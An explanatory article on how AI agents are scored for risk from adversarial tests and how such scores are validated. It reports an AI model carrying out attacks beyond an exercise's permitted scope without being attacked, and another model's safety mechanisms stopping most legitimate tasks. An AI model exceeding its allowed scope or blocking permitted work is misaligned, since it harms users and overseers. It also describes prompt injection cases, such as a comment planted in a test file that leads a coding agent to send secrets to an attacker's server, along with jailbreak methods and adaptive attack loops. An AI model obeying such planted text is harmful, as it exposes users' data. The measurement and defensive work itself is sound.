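# How AI agents are scored for risk from adversarial tests, and how such scores are validated

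## What a behavioural risk score is

A behavioural risk score is a number that summarises the results of many test attacks on an AI agent. It is meant to show how likely an attacker is to make the agent cause harm, and how bad that harm would be. An agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools and software that let it take actions such as running commands, reading mail, editing files and moving money. Testers attack agents in sealed-off copies of a working environment and count how often the attacks work.

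Hofer, Fischer and Baader, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, describe a typical case from their testing at the software security company Snyk. A developer asks a coding agent to get a failing test to pass. The agent has a command line and the project's files, and its standing instructions forbid it to send any of those files to outside machines. When it opens the test file, it finds a comment that someone has planted for automated agents, which presents a command as a necessary setup step. The command would send the project's passwords and access keys to a server the attacker controls. The agent either runs the command or ignores the comment and continues with the test. The tester then checks whether the server received the secret, which gives a yes-or-no result.

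The attack goal is the specific harmful outcome the attacker wants, which in this example is the secret arriving at the outside server. An attempt is one try at one attack goal against one fixed configuration of the agent. The judge is whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts human raters, simple text-matching rules and other language models as judges. For the stolen secret, a few lines of code can check whether the file reached the server. For a goal such as writing a convincing phishing message, there is no server to check, and Hofer and colleagues use a language model as the judge.

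The developer in the story is honest, and the attacker never talks to the agent. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack hidden in material that the agent reads while doing legitimate work, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it "agent hijacking", for instance in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Coding agents are particularly vulnerable. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that some text on the code-hosting site GitHub is invisible on the displayed page but present in the raw file, which is what most agents receive. An agent may therefore read text that the person responsible for the project doesn't see on the page.

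In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee might try to talk a personnel assistant into revealing a colleague's salary.

### From yes or no to a number

A single outcome is weak evidence because a language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that ignores the planted comment once may obey it the next time. A tester also cannot prove that no wording of the comment would work, because the possible wordings are effectively endless. Hofer and colleagues compare the situation to cryptography, where "more secure" roughly means that the best known attack requires more resources, not that no attack exists. Testers therefore repeat and vary the attempt, and report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tries that the judge counts as successes.

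In practice, ASR can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attack goals reached at least once. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of twenty attack goals, and ten of the hundred attempts succeed. The ASR over attempts is 10%. If the ten successes all belong to two goals, the ASR over goals is also 10%, but if they are spread across ten goals, it is 50%. The share of goals reached at least once in N attempts is also called ASR@N, so in this example it is ASR@5.

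To turn success rates into a risk score, someone has to decide how much each attack goal matters. In an invented example, testers attack each of two agents 100 times to steal a secret and 100 times to make it reveal its own instructions, which is less serious. The first agent gives up the secret 10 times and its instructions 40 times; the second gives up the secret 40 times and its instructions 10 times. Both have an ASR of 25%. The testers rate the severity of the theft at 9 out of 10 and the disclosure at 2, multiply each success rate by its severity, average the two products and scale the result to a range of 0 to 1,000. The first agent scores 85 and the second 190. The scores differ because of the severity weights, which are a judgement about harm that the tests can't provide.

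Snyk's scheme follows the same broad pattern but has more steps. In a snapshot from 16 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra scored 83 and GPT-OSS 120B scored 316, where lower is better.

A score can also account for severity at an earlier point. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action the agent took instead of giving a yes or no. When applied to AgentDojo, an existing set of prompt injection tests, this grading showed that a defence with an attack success rate of zero still let through an action outside the permitted scope. A rate of zero therefore depends on what the judge checks for.

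### The model and the deployed agent

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The same model can run in many harnesses that give it different access and apply different checks, so a score for the model is not interchangeable with a score for an agent that uses it.

One of Snyk's test agents shows how risk depends on an agent's tools and data as well as its model. The agent answers employees' questions about personnel records, and its salary lookup tool returns any employee's record without checking who is asking. An employee can therefore learn a colleague's pay unless the model refuses. If the tool checked authorisation, the same model could not leak a colleague's salary through it, even though it would be just as easy to persuade. With no tools or records, the model would have no salary to leak. The severity of a successful attack also depends on the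 agent. Hofer and colleagues note that the same disclosure might be a privacy incident for a personnel agent and an inconvenience for a chatbot.

Measured rates differ just as much. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. For the newer Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives no successes across 129 browser scenarios and a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan.

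Safeguards outside the model also change the ASR. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker, which changes its attack in response to what the agent does. The ASR was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with the company's improved safeguards. These are a developer's measurements of its own product, but the comparison is clean because the model was the same in both cases.

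Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRiskBench*, ran the same 450 indirect attacks on every combination of three models and three harnesses, 4,050 runs in all. They counted an attack as successful only if the harmful effect occurred in the test environment, so an agent that agreed to the planted instruction, or tried to follow it and failed, did not count. Averaged over harnesses, the attack success rate (ASR) was 58.81% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, 49.11% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.44% for Claude Opus 5. Averaged over models, the ASRs for the three harnesses differed by at most 5.41 percentage points.

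So the model mattered more than the harness, at least among these nine agents. The harness still made a large difference for some models. For example, DeepSeek's attack success rate (ASR) was 51.56% in the Claude Code harness and 68.44% in Codex. Opus 5 had a low average ASR but was vulnerable to one type of attack, in which content from the network leads the agent to delete or corrupt a critical asset. This attack succeeded in 17 of 30 runs, including all ten in Claude Code.

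The team kept an attack in the test set only if it had worked in at least two of three trial runs on a baseline agent, so the overall ASR of 37.46% is not an estimate of how often attacks work in general. Part of the result for Opus 5 also seems to come from safety mechanisms that refuse or interrupt risky operations. It completed less than a third of the legitimate tasks in two of the three harnesses, and attacks are less likely to succeed when an agent stops working.

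Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, argue that safety emerges from the interaction of models, tools, data and the software that coordinates them, and is not a fixed attribute of a model. Hofer and colleagues accept that context matters but still score models. They define a model's risk as the risk of the agents built on it, aggregated over a representative set of deployments, which are currently a chatbot, a coding agent, a personnel agent and a personal assistant. The large gaps between models in *EvoRiskBench* give some support to using these scores for a first screening. But because each score combines four deployments, it is only a rough guide for a company whose own agent resembles none of them.

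### Other numbers with the same name

People also use "risk score" for numbers that involve no attacks by the scorer. For example, Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes a score built from vendors' public documents, published security research and public registers of known vulnerabilities. An automated pipeline grades each agent on its exposure to attack, the damage it could do if compromised, and its listed defences. Someone using this method could learn that the coding agent in the opening case reads files from strangers, has access to secrets and can send data out, but not what the agent does when it opens the test file.

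Scores of this kind take little enough work to cover a whole market, and they draw attention to potential damage, which a success rate leaves out. Their weakness is the evidence behind them. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that when the AIRQ project scored 100 agents in 2026, 83% of the claimed defences had no independent verification. The AIRQ score is also easy to misread. It measures how much capability an organisation can safely adopt, so a higher score is better, yet if two agents have equal exposure and equal defences, the one that could do more damage scores higher.

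Another kind of score comes from watching what an agent does when nobody attacks it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated environment, with the safeguards that normally block such activity switched off. Hinton (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Asked Permission. An Automated Reply Said Use Your Best “Judgement”*, reports that the model completed an attack on software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 29.2% measures how often the model did this without an attacker's involvement, so it differs from an attack success rate, even though the two look alike. A filter that strips planted instructions out of incoming documents would not prevent this behaviour, and an agent that never exceeds its scope by itself may still obey instructions planted in a test file.

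From here on, "behavioural risk score" means a score computed from the outcomes of attacks. A higher score can mean more risk or less, depending on the scale. A risk score, such as Snyk's, rises with the likelihood and usually the severity of successful attacks. A resilience score rises as the agent withstands more attacks or stronger ones. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports both an overall security score, where higher is safer, and an unsafe outcome rate, where higher is worse.

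### Who wants such a score

Buyers want a behavioural risk score so they can choose between products, or between ways of setting up the same product. A pass mark that requires every attack to fail will not help them much. Gray Swan hosted a public competition, and CAISI helped analyse the data. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and they found at least one successful attack on every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and CAISI presents this kind of comparison as information for people choosing a model. A buyer also needs to know which build the testers attacked. Help Net Security reports that the same platform can score very differently as shipped and as configured by the customer, and that the AIRQ team recommends scoring both.

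Developers use attack tests to decide whether a new version is fit for release and whether a safeguard is worth keeping. Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, this way and found that the largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection. For these decisions, the change in score between versions under the same attacks matters more than the score itself.

An insurer has to decide whether to offer cover and at what price. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, Jean Eaglesham reports that insurers often underwrite AI policies using simulations that test how likely errors are. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some of these policies cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose. A score averaged over many deployments is therefore poorly suited to these policies.

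Public evaluators such as CAISI and AISI compare systems from different companies and can warn about the weak ones. For example, CAISI found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. These comparisons require testing every company's system under equal conditions, which a developer tracking only its own product doesn't have to arrange.

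### Three questions for any score

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability, which nobody observes directly, that an attack will succeed for a stated range of goals, under stated conditions and by a stated definition of success. In their medical comparison, 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, but these figures don't support a conclusion about the treatments if one covers two years and the other three. Similarly, an ASR from an attacker with one attempt isn't comparable to an ASR from an attacker with a hundred, even if both teams counted carefully.

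In Snyk's August snapshot, GPT 5.6 Terra scored 83 and GPT 5.5 scored 92. The scores alone can't show whether that difference is real or due to variation between runs. Hofer and colleagues are still working on proper uncertainty estimates, with enough repetitions to distinguish two models from run-to-run variation. They also maintain that the ordering of models tested under the same conditions holds even where the absolute values are too low. That is plausible for scores as far apart as 83 and 316, but supporting it for 83 and 92 would require the missing uncertainty estimates.

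To validate a risk score, researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, the score with results from different attacks, and, hardest of all, the forecast with incidents at organisations that use the agent. Hofer and colleagues calibrate their language-model judges against examples that people have labelled. They list error bars and a systematic check that the test tasks measure what they should as work in progress.

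## Deciding what the score should estimate

Nobody can check whether an attack success rate (ASR) is accurate without knowing which true quantity it should match. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand. In a drug trial, the estimand might be the share of all patients with a disease who would survive three years on the drug, and the share who survived in the trial is the estimate. For attacks on AI systems, Chouldechova and colleagues call the estimand the attack success probability. Their definition has three parts:

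- The success criterion determines which responses or actions count as harm. For the coding agent that meets a planted command, the tester has to decide whether an attempt to send the secret counts if a firewall stops it.
- The goal distribution sets out which harmful outcomes attackers pursue and in what proportions.
- The conditions cover everything the attacker has to work with, such as the number of attempts, the available time and any knowledge of the agent.

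The attack success probability is α = P[s(R; G) = 1], where G is a goal drawn from the goal distribution, R is what the agent does when attacked under the stated conditions, and s equals 1 if R meets the success criterion for G. Testers have no direct access to s or to the full distribution, so they use a judge in place of s and a finite list of goals in place of the distribution.

A precise definition can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts every response containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful. The tester could measure the rate of such responses almost perfectly and still learn nothing about safety.

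### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing for the claim at hand. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its estimand. Measurement validity fails if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on one agent's output than on the other's, or if the supposedly harmful test prompts are harmless.

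In their medical comparison, the new treatment's higher survival rate is a fact about the trial. The researchers need a large enough sample to conclude that the treatment would also do better for other patients. They also need to argue that survival is the right thing to compare, given side effects and cost, before calling the treatment superior. If they compare two-year survival with three-year survival, a larger sample won't correct the mismatch, and confidence intervals won't reveal it, because they describe only sampling variation.

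An adaptive attacker sends different text to each agent, but the agents' attack success rates can still be comparable if the goals, the success criterion and the attacker's budget are the same. Running the same fixed test on two agents doesn't make the comparison fair if one developer has trained its model on that test.

### 392 samples against one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 comparison of two jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 13B Chat, a now outdated model. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89, and an established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), had 0.31. They concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

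Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model's words are sampled. Huang and colleagues took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model then selected the most promising response for the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this selection lowers the ASR only modestly compared with counting a request as a success if any of its responses succeeds, so 0.89 is close to the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 392 tries. GCG adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues took only one response to the request with the final string added.

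If each response has probability p of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful response in 392 is 1 − (1 − p)^392. For p = 0.01, this is about 0.98. A request that works 1% of the time therefore almost always counts as a success under the first method and almost never under the second. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also have given GCG 392 tries, using strings from its intermediate steps.

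They also reran the experiment to see whether the settings mattered, taking 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls randomness). But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, while giving a small chance to others that had practically none.

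A made-up case shows why the spread of success rates across goals matters. If two of ten goals always succeed and the other eight never do, the ASR is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. If all ten goals instead succeed a fifth of the time, the ASR is again 20% after one attempt but practically 100% after 49.

In their last experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues revisited a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. In that study, a jailbreak got credit for a request if any of roughly 50 tries worked, while the unmodified request, used as the baseline, got one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries each on Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature, and the attack success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two teams used different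 judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but most of the apparent advantage of the sophisticated methods could have come from the extra tries. Anyone who builds a score on a new attack method should first check that it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

The same mistake is easy to make with current models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes test results for GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% on a single attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. Comparing Sol's 3.1% with Opus 5's 2.0% would make the models look close, but at 15 attempts each, Sol's rate is ten times Opus 5's.

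### What the score-maker has to fix

**The unit of counting.** Besides attempts and goals, a tester can count campaigns, each of which is a whole effort by one attacker who learns along the way. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial needs a fresh start with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. A tester who counts each message as a separate trial will greatly overstate the evidence.

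Published results often leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on its old Claude 2 model, which was tested on 328 harmful prompts with five sampled responses to each. For four prompts, or 1.2%, the judge considered at least one response worse than a standard refusal. The report doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

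An agent's score depends on what the attacker is trying to make it do. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in documents that seven models worked with, and changed only what the instructions asked for. Some asked for something unrelated to the user's task, such as sending the user to a login page. Others asked for an answer that was mostly correct but got something wrong. Each task got three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate was 0.4% for the unrelated goals and 33.0% for the subtly incorrect answers. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 2.4% and 19.2%. Sol therefore looks safer than Opus 5 against unrelated goals but less safe against subtle errors, though the two models ran with different reasoning settings. For all seven models, a single attempt at a subtle error succeeded more often than three attempts at an unrelated goal.

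The subtle goals are not necessarily the right ones to test. In one banking task, the incorrect outcome is a payment scheduled a day late, while the unrelated goal is a changed password, which is much worse. When Gong and colleagues used goals that stayed close to the task and also met a standard for harmfulness, the rates were 13.9% for Sol and 4.1% for Opus 5. Whoever builds a score has to decide what attackers are likely to want before any of these rates can represent the risk.

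Differences in goals also affect comparisons between types of harm. If an agent has an ASR of 5% for data theft and 20% for false information, it may be more vulnerable to producing false information, or the testers may have written easier goals for that category. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that current practice has no principled way to equalise the difficulty. The comparison would make sense if both sets of goals reflected what people try against deployed systems.

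The score's definition has to state the attacker's budget and knowledge, whether the attacker developed the attack on this agent or another one, and whether the attacker can use a different attack for each goal. Suppose three attacks each achieve three of ten goals, with no overlap. The best single attack has an attack success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can choose among them for each goal achieves 90% of the goals.

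A stronger attacker isn't always more informative. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe agent and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the tested agent is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeded 85% of the time against the acceptable agent, a failure would raise those odds by a factor of only 1.5. The ASR against the unsafe agent is 90% in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone how strongly a failed campaign suggests that an agent is acceptable.

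The score has to estimate risk for a specific deployment, including the agent's tools, instructions and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent, safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The higher figure is of little use to a company that runs the model with those safeguards.

**Average or worst case.** An average over goals suits someone who expects a mix of attacks, but it can hide a weak point, as Claude Opus 5's low average did in the EvoRiskBench tests. Attackers look for weak points, and as Hofer and colleagues observe, they can retry and need the agent to fail only once. A worst-case score, however, tends to get worse as testers add goals or methods, even if the agent stays the same. Two worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the lists of goals and methods used in the tests are equally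 long and equally demanding.

A severity-weighted score is closer to an estimate of the expected harm from an attack than to a probability, and it is harder to interpret. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that a low value on their scale can mean either that the model resisted the attack or that the goal was never very harmful.

### Which choices suit whom

For a buyer, the most useful score estimates the chance that an attacker would reach each goal, given a realistic number of attempts and a setup like the buyer's own. The buyer can then weight each goal by how much the business would lose if an attacker reached it. An average is acceptable for losses the buyer can absorb, but the worst case is a better guide for something like an unauthorised bank transfer.

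An insurer needs the expected loss over the term of a policy, so the estimate has to include severity, preferably in money. The campaign is probably the best unit, because a claim arises if the attacker eventually gets in, however many messages that takes. The insurer should also ask for the success rate of the best single attack when it is reused against every target. If many policyholders use the same model, such an attack could produce many claims at once, and an average over unrelated attacks wouldn't show that risk.

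For a developer comparing two versions of an agent, the rate per attempt is often the most sensitive measure. If the attacker gets many attempts, the rate per goal may reach 100% for both versions, which would hide any improvement. Severity matters less while the goals stay the same. Before release, the developer also needs an attacker who adapts to the new version, because a safeguard may block earlier attacks but not slight variations of them.

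These users can also reasonably want different amounts of evidence. Kaur derives the amount from how much worse it is to accept an unsafe system than to delay unnecessarily. Someone who considers the first error a hundred times as bad, and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe, needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of a hundred. If "unsafe" means a 1% success rate and "acceptable" means 0.5%, this takes 915 independent trials with no successes. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204. For a developer who can withdraw a bad version within an hour, accepting one does much less harm, so far fewer trials are enough.

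### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Hofer and colleagues describe their risk score as a lower bound. Their attacker is a language model that rewrites its attack after each failure until it succeeds or runs out of budget. An attacker with a better model or a larger budget could succeed more often, so the true risk may be higher than the score.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack success rates from Gray Swan's public competition as an upper bound. Participants knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. They could also see which tools it had used and read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear. Real attackers would have to discover or guess most of this, so they would probably succeed less often.

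The same score can be a lower bound on one attacker's success rate and an upper bound on another's. Suppose a test attacker with inside knowledge succeeds 10% of the time against an agent. A more skilled attacker with the same knowledge might succeed 30% of the time, and a typical criminal without that knowledge 1% of the time. The 10% is then a lower bound for the more skilled attacker and an upper bound for the typical criminal.

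However, neither label is fully accurate. Hofer and colleagues' attacker knows the user's task and can retry from the same point after each failure, because the software returns the agent to its earlier state. Someone sending a malicious email has neither advantage, so the score could be too high for ordinary attackers.

The competition's rates could understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. They are averages over every attempt, including those by participants who were still learning. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet participants reached 13 of the 37 goals at least once. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also didn't reveal what had happened. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly 16% of attempts passed the check for the harmful action, but the official ASR was 8.5%. An attacker who only wants money transferred may not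 care whether the user notices afterwards. Dziemian and colleagues limit their claim to attacks within a single turn and warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment.

An incident rate also depends on how often people attack. Suppose two companies use the same agent to read 10,000 emails a month, and the ASR is 2% at both, meaning that each malicious email has a 2% chance of succeeding. The first company, where one email in 10,000 is malicious, can expect an incident about once every four years. The second, where one in 100 is malicious, can expect two a month.

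The kinds of attack in a test matter as well as their number. Kaur shows that a test with no successful attacks puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless there is reason to think the test resembles what the agent will face. An agent could pass every test and still fail almost every time in use if the situations that defeat it are rare in the test and common in practice. When Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries reflect ordinary use, so the test sets might still be close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

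## Running and recording the attacks

After defining the score, the testers need attacks. They can take them from a fixed list, have software develop them during the test, or invite people to compete at breaking the agent. This choice has a large effect on the score. In one experiment from October 2026, the attack success rate (ASR) against the same agent rose from 0.59% with attacks copied from web pages to 95.41% after software revised them.

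### Three sources of attacks

A fixed attack set is the same for every agent. AgentDojo, for example, pairs legitimate tasks with attack goals and inserts ready-made text where the agent will read it. Testers pay only to run the agent, and other teams can repeat the test exactly. But the set covers only attacks its designers thought of. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and improving it. They also added missing attack goals, such as copying out all of a user's cloud files, and the agent they tested often achieved them. Fixed sets also go out of date quickly. AgentDojo appeared in 2024, and by mid-2025 fixed attacks no longer worked on newly released leading models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

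An automated adaptive attacker costs more because testers also pay for the model that writes the attacks. In *SIRAJ*, Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens (word fragments) written by attackers that had up to three rounds to refine each test case. Against an agent built on GPT-5-mini, the large model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 9,900 tokens per test case. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the job wrote about 3,300 and succeeded slightly more often.

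Software can also produce more varied tests. Zhou and colleagues' generated tests covered an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls for each agent and type of harm, compared with 5.8 for a fixed set. When they used only as many tests as the fixed set had, the average fell to 6.6, so nearly all of the gain came from having more tests.

Other teams often can't repeat a test that used an adaptive attacker. Kurakin and colleagues found that most developers keep their attack code or attacker models private to prevent misuse. Adaptive attackers also go out of date as agents improve. Hofer and colleagues expect attack success rates to shrink towards zero as newer models resist their current attacker, which would make the models hard to tell apart. They plan to use stronger attackers, but then a change in an agent's score may come from the new attacker rather than the agent.

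Human competitions are the hardest to repeat. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran for a month in spring 2025, with almost 2,000 participants and $171,800 in prizes. Participants improve during a competition, so nobody could run it again under the same conditions. OpenAI's o3 model was added late, which may have inflated its ASR, presumably because participants had already practised on other models. But CAISI values competitions because people find attacks that work on agents that resist the known ones. Once organisers collect those attacks, they become less effective over time, like any other fixed set. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from Gray Swan's platform succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

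A fixed set of attacks is good enough for checking that a new version hasn't become worse, as long as nobody takes a low attack success rate (ASR) as proof of safety. If others will rely on the score, the test needs an adaptive attacker, and an occasional competition can reveal attacks that attacker misses.

### The adaptive loop

Hofer and colleagues' test software shows how an automated attack works. For an indirect prompt injection, it goes through these steps:

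1. The testers leave a placeholder where a stranger's text could realistically appear, such as a line on a bill. They then give the agent a legitimate task, such as paying that bill.
2. The agent works normally until one of its tools returns content that contains the placeholder. The software pauses the run and keeps a copy of the agent's conversation and the environment.
3. The attacker model writes a candidate, which is a piece of text meant to bring about the attack goal. It knows the user's task, the goal and something about the environment. The software replaces the placeholder with the candidate, and the agent reads the bill as if the text had always been there.
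4. A judge model examines the agent's reply and tool calls. It scores how far the agent complied with the attack goal and adds written feedback.
5. If the candidate failed, the software rewinds the agent and the environment to the saved state. The attacker model uses the score and the feedback to write a new candidate.
6. The loop ends when the judge accepts a candidate as successful or the budget runs out. The agent then carries on to the end of the task with the best candidate in place, and a separate check decides whether it reached the attack goal.

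Only the final check counts towards the ASR. An attack counts as one success whether it needed two candidates or fifty, so testers should also record how many candidates the attacker used.

Rewinding ensures that every candidate attack is tested with the same conversation, files and earlier tool results. Without it, a failed candidate could make the agent more likely to resist the next one, or could delete a file. The tester then couldn't tell whether the tenth candidate worked because of its wording or because of the nine before it. Even with rewinding, the agent's responses can vary randomly.

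Real attackers can't reset an agent after a failed attempt. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) assumes a more realistic attacker, who has one chance to place text in a source and can't intervene after the agent starts work. A real attacker's failed email also stays in the mailbox, where the user or a filter may notice it, whereas failed candidates in the test loop are discarded unseen.

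An attacker can get some of the same benefit by practising on a private copy of the agent and sending only the best attack. Testers can imitate this by developing attacks on some tasks and measuring the ASR on others. The result is closer to what a well-prepared attacker would achieve without knowing the user's exact task.

### How attacker effort changes the rate

CAISI used separate tasks to develop and test attacks in experiments it published in January 2025. Its agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The strongest of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks had an ASR of 11%. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on randomly selected tasks in a simulated workplace. On the remaining tasks, the strongest new attack had an ASR of 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, although nobody had designed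 them for those environments.

CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised the average ASR across five attack goals from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The agent was the same in all these tests, so a report that gave only the 11% would have badly understated what a determined attacker could do.

The 2025 Gray Swan competition shows how much the result also depends on the unit of counting. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers reported an average ASR of 12.7% because they divided successes by user sessions, not attempts. The rate was 100% when counted by attack goal, because participants made every model commit every type of violation they were asked to produce.

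The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. With one try per goal, the attacks achieved between 20% and 60% of the goals, depending on the model. With ten tries, they achieved nearly all the goals on most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers kept only attacks that had already worked, chosen from a month of attempts by other people.

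Later in 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* showed that adaptive attackers could defeat defences that had seemed strong in earlier tests. Newer results support this. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections from live websites and tried them on seven models acting as browser agents. For each of 1,024 tasks, they started with the original text. If it failed, software revised it based on what the agent had done and tried again, for up to 64 attempts in total.

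| Model | ASR with the original text | ASR after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

With the original attack text, GPT-5.5 looked about four times as resistant as Sonnet 5. Adapted attacks, however, succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5. A buyer who relied on the fixed attacks would have chosen the model less resistant to a persistent attacker. Some of the increase in successful attacks may come from having 64 tries instead of one.

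The attacker's skill matters as well as the number of tries. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 copies of an attacker model share notes while searching for prompt injections. Each attack goal was a harmless but unrelated tool call, so an agent couldn't pass just by recognising harm. When the attackers were Google's smaller Flash models, no attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 150 attempts in any of the 100 scenarios. When Argon was the attacker, the attack success rate was 13% within 150 attempts and 34% within the full budget of 320. These rates don't apply to Google's products, because the team switched off the safeguards outside the model.

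The attackers also improved when they could learn from earlier scenarios. With no stored strategies, Argon had an ASR of 65% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the software saved each successful strategy for use in later scenarios, the ASR rose to 95%. Scenarios attacked this way don't count as separate trials.

Two attackers given the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of compute and preparation. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that on the same hardware, 100 attempts by its attacker can use less compute than 10 by another attacker, PIMiner. PIMiner had also built its library of strategies on the same tests and against the same model before its first counted attempt. A fair comparison needs to include the compute used per attempt and any preparation.

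### Recording what happened

Where possible, testers should judge an attempt by its effect on the environment, such as a stolen secret reaching the attacker's server. This works even if the agent encoded the secret or took a route the testers hadn't expected. Kurakin and colleagues use a check that needs fewer resources and looks only at the agent's next turn after it reads the injection. Hofer and colleagues object to grading a single tool call because the harmful one may come several steps later.

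Some effects take even longer to appear, as when an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory for a later conversation. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* describes a scale that the company's testing product uses to grade such attacks. The most serious grade requires the agent to store the information and rely on it in a later session, so a test that stops after one session can't assign it.

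A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close a failed attack came to succeeding. Zhu and Yang therefore list, in order, the K tool calls that would achieve the attack goal, and count how many the agent makes in that order before it misses one. If that count is M, the progress score is R = M/K. In one of their banking cases, the sequence is to look up scheduled payments and then make two transfers. An agent that looks up the payments and makes only one transfer scores 2/3. Other calls in between don't affect the score.

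An adaptive attacker can learn more from progress scores than from repeated failures, but the scores are harder to interpret as risk. Looking up scheduled payments may be part of the user's legitimate task, so an agent can score 1/3 without having obeyed the attacker. An agent can also reach the attack goal by a different route and get a low score, which is why Zhu and Yang still define success by whether the agent reached the goal. Testers also can't treat the scores as probabilities, because ten half-finished thefts aren't equivalent to five completed ones.

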